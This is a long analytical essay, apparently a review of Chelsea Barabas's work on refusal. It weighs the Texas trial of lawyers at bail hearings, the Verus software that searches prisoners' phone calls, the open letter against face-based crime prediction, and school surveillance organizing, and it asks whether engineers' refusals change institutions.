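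A list of limitations would not have fixed the choice of comparison, however. A monitor helps someone who would otherwise be in jail but burdens someone who would otherwise go home without one, and court records seldom show which alternative the judge had in mind. The data would also have covered little beyond missed hearings and new arrests, so even an unbiased estimate would have omitted the harms that monitored people complain about. Since the team wanted the study mainly to get other data, declining was reasonable. But Barabas mentions no counteroffer, such as asking the courts to start recording housing and work, and she does not report whether another team did the study, so it is hard to say what the refusal achieved beyond keeping her own group out of it.

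### A lawyer on half the days

In 2020 a network of bail funds contacted Barabas and other researchers about a randomized trial by Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab. The lab wanted to test whether people are more likely to get out of jail if they have a lawyer at their first appearance before a judge. A little more than half of US states have no rule requiring one (Vavonese and Watkins, 2025, *Counsel at First Appearance*). Barabas cites the lab's July 2020 announcement, which names Hays County, Texas. *The Causal Impact of Counsel at First Appearance* (Naufal, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) covers a trial in Hays and one other county, so this is the trial she discusses.

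Katy Naples-Mitchell, a lawyer at another Harvard center, the Charles Hamilton Houston Institute for Race and Justice, argued that the money should go to lawyers because research had already shown that they help and that detention harms people. She also pointed out that governments expand policing and jails on far weaker evidence than they demand before cutting them back. Barabas adds that the trial began as Covid-19 was spreading through jails and many people were calling for releases. In her view, the lab had treated the known benefit of lawyers as an open question.

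Jim Greiner, who directs the lab, said the trial could supply "concrete evidence" that would lead to useful policy changes. Speaking to Law360 about such trials in general, he compared them to Covid-19 vaccine trials and said, "The seriousness of the consequence is a reason to study rigorously". Bret Bucklen, head of research for Pennsylvania's prisons, told Law360 that withholding a program is unethical only if people already know it works.

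The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. There was a good deal of evidence that detention harms people, but much less that a lawyer with a few minutes to prepare can get them released. Naples-Mitchell told Law360 that it was indefensible to deny a control group pretrial release, but the Texas trial denied its control group a lawyer, not release. Neither county had provided lawyers at these hearings before, so the control group got the same hearing that everyone would have had without the trial.

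The researchers randomly chose the days on which lawyers attended, since lawyers and courts could not easily plan around a separate draw for each person. Each county held one session every morning, and over 371 days lawyers attended about half of them. On those days, two local lawyers divided the list, spoke to each person by video for about nine minutes, and argued before the magistrate, the judge who sets bail. They asked about work, family, housing and health, which the magistrate would otherwise have known little about. They took a case further only if the client hired them. The trial covered 5,246 hearings in Hays County, from July 2020 to July 2021, and 2,988 in Potter County, where it started and finished about two months later.

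### What happened in the two counties

Lawyers lowered average bail from about $15,000 to $12,500 in Hays County and from about $11,400 to $10,700 in Potter County, according to *Counsel at First Appearance Evaluation* (Naufal, Patterson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the same trial. The effects on release were smaller and differed by county.

| Share of people who | Hays, no lawyer | Hays, lawyer | Potter, no lawyer | Potter, lawyer |
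|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got release without money bail on every charge | 34% | 35% | 13% | 16% |
| Left jail within one day | 69% | 68% | 47% | 51% |
| Left jail within five days | 74% | 74% | 57% | 61% |
| Got any release conditions | 36% | 50% | 70% | 72% |
| Got limits on movement or contact | 15% | 24% | 35% | 35% |
| Asked for a court-appointed lawyer | 53% | 64% | 80% | 85% |

In Hays, the differences in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. In Potter, the differences in release are statistically significant, but those in conditions are not. The researchers found no effect on new arrests in either county, or on missed hearings in Hays, the only county where they could measure them. They concluded that earlier studies with weaker designs had overestimated the effect of lawyers at this stage.

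The Hays result is hard to interpret because the county also sent a prosecutor to the hearings, but only on days when defense lawyers attended. The San Marcos Record reported that the district attorney had asked the county to hire a prosecutor for these hearings. The trial therefore compared hearings with lawyers on both sides to hearings with none. The prosecutor, who spoke first, could account for some of the extra conditions and for the lack of any effect on release. Magistrates may also have traded lower bail for tighter rules, as Naufal and colleagues suggest, and the trial can't separate these explanations.

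The extra conditions matter to Barabas's own argument because the stricter ones included GPS monitoring and home confinement, the kind of control that Kilgore campaigns against. In Hays, a reform that the objectors regarded as plainly beneficial came with more restrictions and no faster release. Organizers would find this useful to know before asking a county for lawyers, and they could not have learned it from the testimony of people who had faced a magistrate alone.

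"Limited" may understate the effect in Potter. The 2023 evaluation estimated that lawyers reduced time in jail there by an average of 5.6 days, saving the county $391 per person at a cost of $32. Covering every hearing would save about $1.1 million a year. The estimate is shaky because the researchers could follow people only until their first release. Greiner notes in *What is the Impact of Legal Counsel at First Hearings?* (2025), an episode of the lab's podcast Proof Over Precedent, that many people return to jail before trial after a new arrest or a missed hearing.

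Based on the Potter figures, about 60 more of the 1,509 people in the control group would probably have been out of jail within five days if a lawyer had attended every day. Without the trial, nobody would have had a lawyer, and about 60 of the 1,479 people in the other group would probably have stayed in jail longer. The trial therefore looks harmful compared with providing a lawyer every day, but helpful compared with providing none. In asking why not simply pay for the lawyers, Naples-Mitchell assumes that a lawyer could have attended every day.

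### Whether the answer was already available

When the trial began, the direct evidence was limited and old. Two randomized studies, from 1984 and 2001, had found that lawyers increased release. In the second, people with a lawyer were two and a half times as likely to be released without money bail. Both studies covered only poor defendants, and neither was carried out fully as designed. A 2018 study of three New York counties found lower bail with counsel but no increase in releases. Worden, Shteynberg and colleagues noted in *The Impact of Counsel at First Appearance on Pretrial Release* (2020), published the month the trial started, that few studies had examined first appearances in felony cases.

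The lab's side overstated the gap as well. In the trial's public registry entry, *A Crucial Moment in Defense*, Danser (2025) states that nobody had ever systematically evaluated lawyers at first appearance, although the results paper lists those earlier trials. The entry dates from January 2025, more than three years after the experiment ended. Researchers normally register a trial before it starts so that readers can check that they did not choose their outcomes after seeing the data.

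Two studies published in 2023 found larger effects. *The impact of defense counsel at bail hearings*, by Anwar, Bushway and Engberg, compared shifts in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that a public defender covered with shifts that the office could not staff. With a defender, release without money bail rose from 49% to 59% and people were no more likely to miss their next hearing, but rearrests rose in the short term. In Santa Clara County, California, Lacoe, Fischer and Raphael found that early contact with a lawyer made release 28 percentage points more likely. Their study covered only certain charges in the first three months of 2020 and did not assign lawyers at random.

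The Santa Clara lawyers also did much more than the Texas lawyers, who had nine minutes and one hearing. They met clients before the hearing to gather information on the case, and, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, their help could include picking up a client's child from school or finding mental health care. This difference in service, rather than in research quality, may explain part of the gap between 28 points and almost nothing. Naufal and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker designs and don't address this possibility.

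By October 2025 the Center for Justice Innovation, which published Vavonese and Watkins's brief, was calling the evidence for providing lawyers early "clear" and treating implementation as the remaining problem. That overstates the evidence on release, given Hays, and on public safety, given the rearrests in Allegheny County. In 2020 it was reasonable to guess the direction of the effect, but nobody knew its size or the risk of added conditions. Confident guesses about reforms have also often been wrong. *The Structure of the Social World* (2023) argues that most criminal justice reforms show little lasting effect in rigorous tests, although Vital City's *What Is 'Gold Standard' Evidence, Anyway?* replies that strong evidence supports many of them.

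The objectors had a better argument, which is that if people have a right to a lawyer, the county owes one to people in Hays whether or not they get out sooner. Yates (2019) reported in *Federal court orders Galveston County to provide counsel at bail hearings* that in September 2019 a federal court ordered Galveston County, Texas, to provide lawyers at bail hearings for people facing felony charges, because the Constitution required it. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, and Greiner hopes that evidence about what lawyers achieve will help to settle it.

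### What made counties pay for lawyers

Potter County permanently brought back the lawyers in January 2023, after opening a public defender office. This is the best evidence for Greiner's view, although the decision came seven months before the full evaluation, so officials were acting on their experience of the trial or on early figures. Hays had not done the same by 2025, despite support from its commissioners. It did open a public defender office, but the Dripping Springs News attributes that to a campaign begun in 2019 by the local group Mano Amiga and its allies, and to $5 million in federal relief money.

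Travis County, which includes Austin, planned its own trial for 2022, again with no lawyer on half the days. The Austin Monitor put the cost at $562,000, of which $500,000 would come from the foundation Arnold Ventures, the main funder of the trials in Hays and Potter. Lawyers cost $82 per person in Hays, so $500,000 would have paid for lawyers at about 6,100 hearings. But the county stopped after nine days because of staffing shortages and other problems, so money alone would not have been enough.

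Two years later, 37 organizations demanded lawyers immediately, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued. ACLU attorney Trisha Trigilio said the county's new test shifts followed "two years of excuses and delays", according to Community Impact's *ACLU files lawsuit against Travis County for denying arrestees legal counsel* (2024). Her complaint seems similar to Barabas's, though a shortage of lawyers caused more of the delay than waiting for results did. The county settled in December 2025. In the first seven months of 2026, 99% of the people arrested there had a lawyer at their first appearance, according to the ACLU of Texas.

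A lawsuit, not an experiment, achieved this, though the ACLU had gathered evidence of harm in a report that Trigilio describes as based on hundreds of bail hearings in Travis County. Barabas doubts that documenting an injury for an outside judge brings redress, but in this case the documentation helped to bring it. The report resembled CourtWatch MA's notebooks more than the Harvard trial, and the people who commissioned it were already suing.

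## Prison call monitoring, crime prediction from faces, and school surveillance

Barabas uses the term "optimizing harmful systems" for a pitfall in which technical work does exactly what its makers promise, but helps a harmful system work better. Her main example is software that searches prisoners' phone calls.

### Reforms that widen the system

Barabas uses Ruth Wilson Gilmore's distinction between reformist and non-reformist reform. Gilmore writes that big answers come from accumulating smaller achievements, but she opposes defining a problem "solely in terms of the bits that seem easiest to fix". She calls this reformist reform, or "tweak Armageddon". A non-reformist reform is "deliberate change that does not create more obstacles in the larger struggle".

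If a jail transcribed prisoners' calls badly, better transcripts would spare some people from false suspicion, but the jail would also trust the transcripts more and search more calls. Making the calls free would be an equally modest reform, but it would give the jail no new power over anyone. By Gilmore's test, only free calls would be worth pursuing for an abolitionist.

Barabas thinks engineers are especially prone to reformist reform because their training treats how a system is used as a "non-technical" concern. Officials can then present running a prison as a series of technical puzzles, and engineers get a chance to show their skill. Her own team's 2016 plan to audit bail scores fits this description.

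But the test depends on a political forecast that people who want fewer prisons can disagree about. *Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that even "abolition curious" voters fear the indiscriminate elimination of prisons and police, and that there is a political opening for any policy that could remove a lot of both without increasing serious crime. A risk score that allowed a state to close half its prisons would shrink the system but also make the state more dependent on scoring people. Gilmore's definition doesn't specify which effect matters more.

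### Listening for coughs

LEO Technologies, also known as LeoTech, adds its product Verus to the phone systems that prisons and jails already have. Verus downloads recorded calls, transcribes them and searches the transcripts for keywords. It flags calls that contain a keyword, and staff can go straight to the moment when someone said it. In April 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported that at least 26 facilities in 11 states used Verus. According to Prison Legal News, the chief executive, Scott Kernan, said that Verus had transcribed more than 84 million minutes of calls at 6 to 8 cents a minute, which comes to between $5 million and $6.7 million. He also acknowledged that no outsider audited the accuracy of Verus.

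When Covid-19 arrived, the company began to sell the software as a form of care. In a March 19 post, LeoTech (2020) wrote that flagged calls "help personnel identify sick inmates". In April, LeoTech and the National Sheriffs' Association offered sheriffs a 90-day trial. Barabas quotes a marketing promise to pick up "cries for help from vulnerable inmates".

A keyword is a poor test for illness. In an invented example, a jail records 1,000 calls in one week of the pandemic. The prisoner is sick in 20 of them and mentions coughing in 15 of those. Coughing also comes up in 147 of the other 980 calls, because people are worried, joking, or asking after a relative. The search flags 162 calls, but the prisoner is sick in only 15 of them, or 9%. The staff also get 147 transcripts with no medical use, which may contain something else of interest to them.

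In one of LEO Technologies' own examples, a search for "coughing" found a person who said that prisoners would cough on guards if the virus reached the jail. In a brochure, the company described a search for "kill him" in Jefferson County, Alabama, that found a prisoner who was afraid of the virus and said that others planned to kill anyone found to have it. Barabas argues that such stories presented prisoners as a threat rather than as people in danger, while infection and death rates in prison rose to between three and five times those outside.

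She calls these threats outlandish and unsubstantiated, which is too hasty a judgment in the Alabama case. Jail staff who hear of a plan to kill sick people should look into it. But the call is better evidence of fear than of a plot, and testing and treatment would have done more to reduce that fear than a keyword search could.

Monitoring may also have made it harder to find sick people. One person told The Intercept about fears that saying "coughing" on the phone might put a whole dormitory under lockdown, and about discussions of using code words. Speaking Spanish would not have avoided detection, since Kernan confirmed that the software handled Spanish and "even Spanglish". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that David Fathi of the ACLU called the idea of using monitoring to find sick people absurd, and said that prisons that wanted sick people to come forward should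 stop charging them for medical care. The Prison and Jail Innovation Lab's *The New Panopticon* acknowledges that such tools may have health benefits, but warns that people whose calls are flagged could be misinterpreted and punished.

Kernan answered the criticism by saying that Verus only points to a moment in a call. "What they do with that information is purely out of our control," he said. Barabas sees this as a common habit among engineers, who build a system and leave the responsibility to whoever uses it. Kernan was right that the company did not decide whom a jail punished, but it did choose to advertise Verus as a way to find coughing threats and murder plots.

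LEO Technologies also defended Verus as "non-biased", saying it analyzes only the words in a call and not the caller's identity. Software can ignore a caller's race and still transcribe some voices worse than others. Eiger, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Before, During, and After Incarceration*, report that more than 50 advocacy groups demanded an end to Verus in New York prisons, partly because of its higher error rate for Black voices. An engineer who reduced the error rate would protect some people from false alerts but would also remove one of the best arguments against the product. The groups asked New York to stop using Verus, not to fix it, and Barabas would have given the same advice.

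She returned to the software in *Care as (Re)Capture* (2023). The 2022 article had concentrated on how Verus made prisoners look dangerous, and the later one adds that officials used it to shield their institutions from liability for neglect. Eiger and colleagues cite the article on how far the monitoring spread, reporting that staff flagged calls that contained the Spanish word for lawyer and calls in which people tried to expose cover-ups of outbreaks. If so, the tool distracted from poor medical care and also alerted officials to complaints about it.

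In the article, Barabas also widens the idea of "data colonialism", which other writers have mostly used for companies that extract data for profit. Barabas applies it to the way governments use data to absorb protest movements and preserve the logic of prison.

The Intercept's report suggests that general monitoring of calls came before the search for sick prisoners, since some of the facilities it counted in April 2020 used Verus for other purposes. Eiger and colleagues describe the opposite order, in which the search for sick prisoners expanded into general monitoring. The Intercept's account supports Barabas's argument better, because in it a security product acquired a medical justification.

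### The letter against predicting crime from faces

In May 2020 Harrisburg University, in Pennsylvania, announced a paper called "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing". The university claimed that the software could identify criminals from photographs "with 80% accuracy and with no racial bias" and would help police prevent crime. One of the researchers was a former New York police officer. VentureBeat reported that the university withdrew the announcement after harsh criticism, then issued an identical one in June.

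Barabas and five others had meanwhile founded the Coalition for Critical Technology, which grew out of an angry tweet about the paper. They addressed their open letter, "Abolish the #TechToPrisonPipeline", to Springer, the publisher the university had named. As with bail scores, the coalition argued that criminal records reflect whom the police arrest and how judges rule. It also argued that better records would not solve the problem, because criminality is not a trait that can be seen in a face. Societies decide what counts as a crime and change their minds about it, so a model trained on photographs of convicted people would at best learn what convicted people look like.

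The coalition's letter demanded that Springer drop the paper and publicly explain why, that it condemn such methods and acknowledge its own part in encouraging them, and that it join other publishers in refusing similar studies in future. Barabas explained the choice of a publisher as the target in MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020), saying that race science keeps coming back "because publishers publish it". The letter had 2,435 signatures by the time two of its organizers gave an interview for Radical AI's *Resistance Against the Tech to Prison Pipeline*.

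Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. It said the series editor decided on June 16, after peer review, to reject it and told the authors on June 22, a day before the letter spread widely on Twitter. If that is right, the letter did not stop the paper, although the criticism in May might have influenced the reviewers. Barabas later described the campaign as a demand that journals "rescind offers to publish", but by Springer's account it had made no offer. Springer kept the reviewers' reasons confidential. The organizers told Radical AI that none of their demands had been fully met.

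The letter's third demand would have limited what other people could publish, including people who had not yet written anything. This is quite different from what Barabas's team did when it turned down the electronic monitoring study. The team gave up its own time and data, and anyone who disagreed could still do the study.

In December 2020, a group of researchers and educators defended academic freedom in *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. They condemned "all attempts to coerce scientific activities" into supporting or opposing particular political beliefs. They were writing about boycotts and similar pressure in general, but their principle applies to a demand that publishers reject a whole class of research. Most signers of the coalition's letter had probably not read the paper they opposed, since the university and a coauthor refused to give MIT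 Technology Review a copy.

The coalition replies that publication is already a form of selection and has consequences. A published paper gives a police department a reason to buy the software and the next researcher a reason to build on it. Biometric Update quotes the organizers asking how publication might "legitimize, incentivize, monetize, or otherwise enable" harm. Nobody has a right to appear in a particular book series, and a researcher whose paper is turned down can still post it online.

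This is a good answer to the first demand, because claiming to detect a trait that faces cannot show is a scientific error, and reviewers are supposed to catch such errors. It works less well for the third, because the letter opposed predicting criminality from criminal records as well as from faces. A strict publisher might therefore also reject research on bail scores that predict rearrest, including studies that expose the scores' flaws. Publishers could avoid this by requiring researchers to show that their data measure what they claim, which would have excluded the Harrisburg paper without banning research on a whole subject.

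### School surveillance in Houston

Barabas addresses engineers less in her recent work. She and Clarence Okoh, both leaders of the NOTICE Coalition, helped run the No Data About Us Without Us fellowship, in which eight organizers, artists and educators from Houston, Chicago and the Twin Cities studied the surveillance of schoolchildren. The Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, a Minnesota group, had designed the original program for parents.

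In *No Data About Us Without Us*, Barabas and Okoh (2025) describe surveillance that schools have bought or agreed to. Schools in Alabama, Texas and Minnesota have put sensors and microphones in bathrooms to catch pupils who vape or bully. A Florida district worked with police on secret lists of "at-risk youth". In a national survey of 3,000 teachers, nearly 90% reported at least one form of AI surveillance in their schools.

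The fellows made poetry, puppets and portraits about surveillance, ran workshops on digital rights, trained young people and did research in their communities. Two of them, Tammie Lang Campbell and Chinelo Dike, came from Fort Bend County, near Houston. Campbell had spent decades defending children there against harsh school discipline. Barabas and Okoh (2025) recount in *Seeds of Kinship* that Dike, then a high school student, sought Campbell's advice in 2020 while drawing up demands for the school district.

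Campbell also supplied the case that opens the first essay. In September 2024, police in central Texas arrested a 14-year-old during his first class of the day over a joke on social media that authorities treated as a "terroristic threat". He had been in juvenile detention for three days when his family reached Campbell. Barabas and Okoh introduce the story by asking whom to call "when AI labels your child a criminal", but they don't identify any software that found the joke. A classmate or a teacher could have reported it, so the case is better evidence of how severely a school can respond to a post than of what AI contributed.

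Engineers can refuse by withholding their skills, as the student teams Graeff advised could because their partners needed designers. Parents and pupils in Fort Bend have no design work to withhold, and a child cannot easily stay out of a school bathroom. They can learn what the district has installed, tell other families and press for its removal, which is closer to what Zong and Matias call refusal from below. Barabas organized the program and wrote about it, in line with her second mode of refusal.

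Barabas and Okoh call the program a "rare and vital experiment" and admit that money for such work is scarce. They do not report that any district removed a device or changed a rule as a result. The first essay appeared in October 2025, so it may be too early to expect such changes.

### Whether saying no changes anything

Barabas made the case for refusal to designers in an October 2020 Medium essay, *To Build a Better Future, Designers Need to Start Saying "No"*. Her 2022 article cites the essay for the idea of refusal as "a beginning that starts with an end", meaning that people who drop a harmful project make room for a better one. However, others may continue the harmful project.

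LeoTech can replace an engineer who leaves, because many people can build a keyword search and vendors can rent the harder parts from other companies. Verus runs on Amazon's cloud service, and Axon's program for drafting police reports relies on a general-purpose model from OpenAI, according to Eiger and colleagues. Nobody else had the Massachusetts Bail Fund's data, so the fund was in a much better position to refuse.

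People who refuse in large numbers are harder to replace, and Barabas points to the thousands of employees at companies such as Google and Microsoft who protested against military contracts. Even when a whole company refuses, others may not follow. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition to police, and Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year. Vice asked 45 other companies whether they would also stop selling to police, and most did not answer.

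Barabas does not directly address replacement, but she quotes Sara Ahmed's view that refusals create "new paths for others to follow", which implies that each one makes the next more likely. The 2020 letter provides a small example. One of its organizers told Radical AI that a researcher who had done similar work came forward to say it had been a mistake. People may also refuse simply to avoid taking part in a project they think is wrong, but Barabas recommends refusal as a way to change institutions, so her argument depends on it having some effect on them.

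Another worry is that people who leave can no longer influence the project. In *Charting the Moral Universe*, Prock, Bertini and Correll (2026) interviewed 20 experienced data visualization practitioners about the values in their work, and several talked about saying no. One had refused to cut off a chart's vertical axis, a change that can exaggerate differences. Others preferred to argue from inside the project and propose an alternative, because, as one said, "if you offer a problem without a solution, you're not gonna get anywhere". That practitioner also advised being very strict at the start about whom to work with, having once had doubts about a project when it was too late to pull out.

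Barabas would agree with much of this, because she counts renegotiating a project as refusal, as well as leaving it. But there is little to renegotiate with Verus if the objection is to any searching of prisoners' calls. An engineer who stayed might at least keep conversations with lawyers out of the system. Recordings of such calls can be stolen, as they were in 2015, when hackers took more than 14,000 from Securus, another prison phone company. An engineer who followed Barabas's advice to disengage would give up the chance to add that protection. But a product that reliably left out lawyers' calls would be easier to defend in court and to sell to more prisons. I would not expect every abolitionist to reach the same answer when applying Gilmore's test here.

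Refusing can also cost people their jobs. One of the practitioners would not tell anyone to turn down "work that they need to put food on the table", and suggested that people in that position do the job as honestly as they can. Barabas addresses this by limiting her demand to people with relative privilege, who can refuse on behalf of others. That makes the demand fairer, but it then applies to fewer people and could leave the least secure workers to build what their colleagues turned down. Everyone Prock and colleagues interviewed had at least eight years' experience, and the average was 19, so the interviews can't show what the least secure workers think. As a partial remedy, Graeff suggests teaching students to refuse harmful designs and celebrating them when they do.

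The survey by Eiger and colleagues gives some idea of what vendors are selling after several years of such refusals. One of the researchers went to the American Correctional Association's September 2025 congress, the largest annual trade show for prison technology in the United States, and collected material from 53 vendors. The team then found 122 products in the vendors' catalogs and sorted them into 11 types. Verus was still on the market, as was Aida, a chatbot that interviews prisoners to help decide their housing, supervision or parole. Its maker says prisoners "open up" more to a machine than to staff, a sales pitch much like the one for Verus in 2020.

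The survey shows that Verus stayed on the market despite criticism, but it does not show that refusal failed. It is a count from a single year, so it cannot show whether the market is growing. It also omits any product that a company abandoned because engineers would not build it. The authors say their list is not comprehensive, and it leaves out well-known firms such as Palantir and Clearview AI, which did not exhibit at the show. Both have drawn heavy public criticism, so the list is missing some of the firms where refusal was most likely to have had an effect. A better test would compare products whose makers faced organized refusals with similar products whose makers did not.

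Eiger and colleagues report one kind of refusal with a visible result. Many cities have canceled contracts for surveillance technology after residents and others raised concerns. A company can replace an engineer who quits, but hiring won't replace the revenue from a canceled contract. A competitor may still win the next contract, though.
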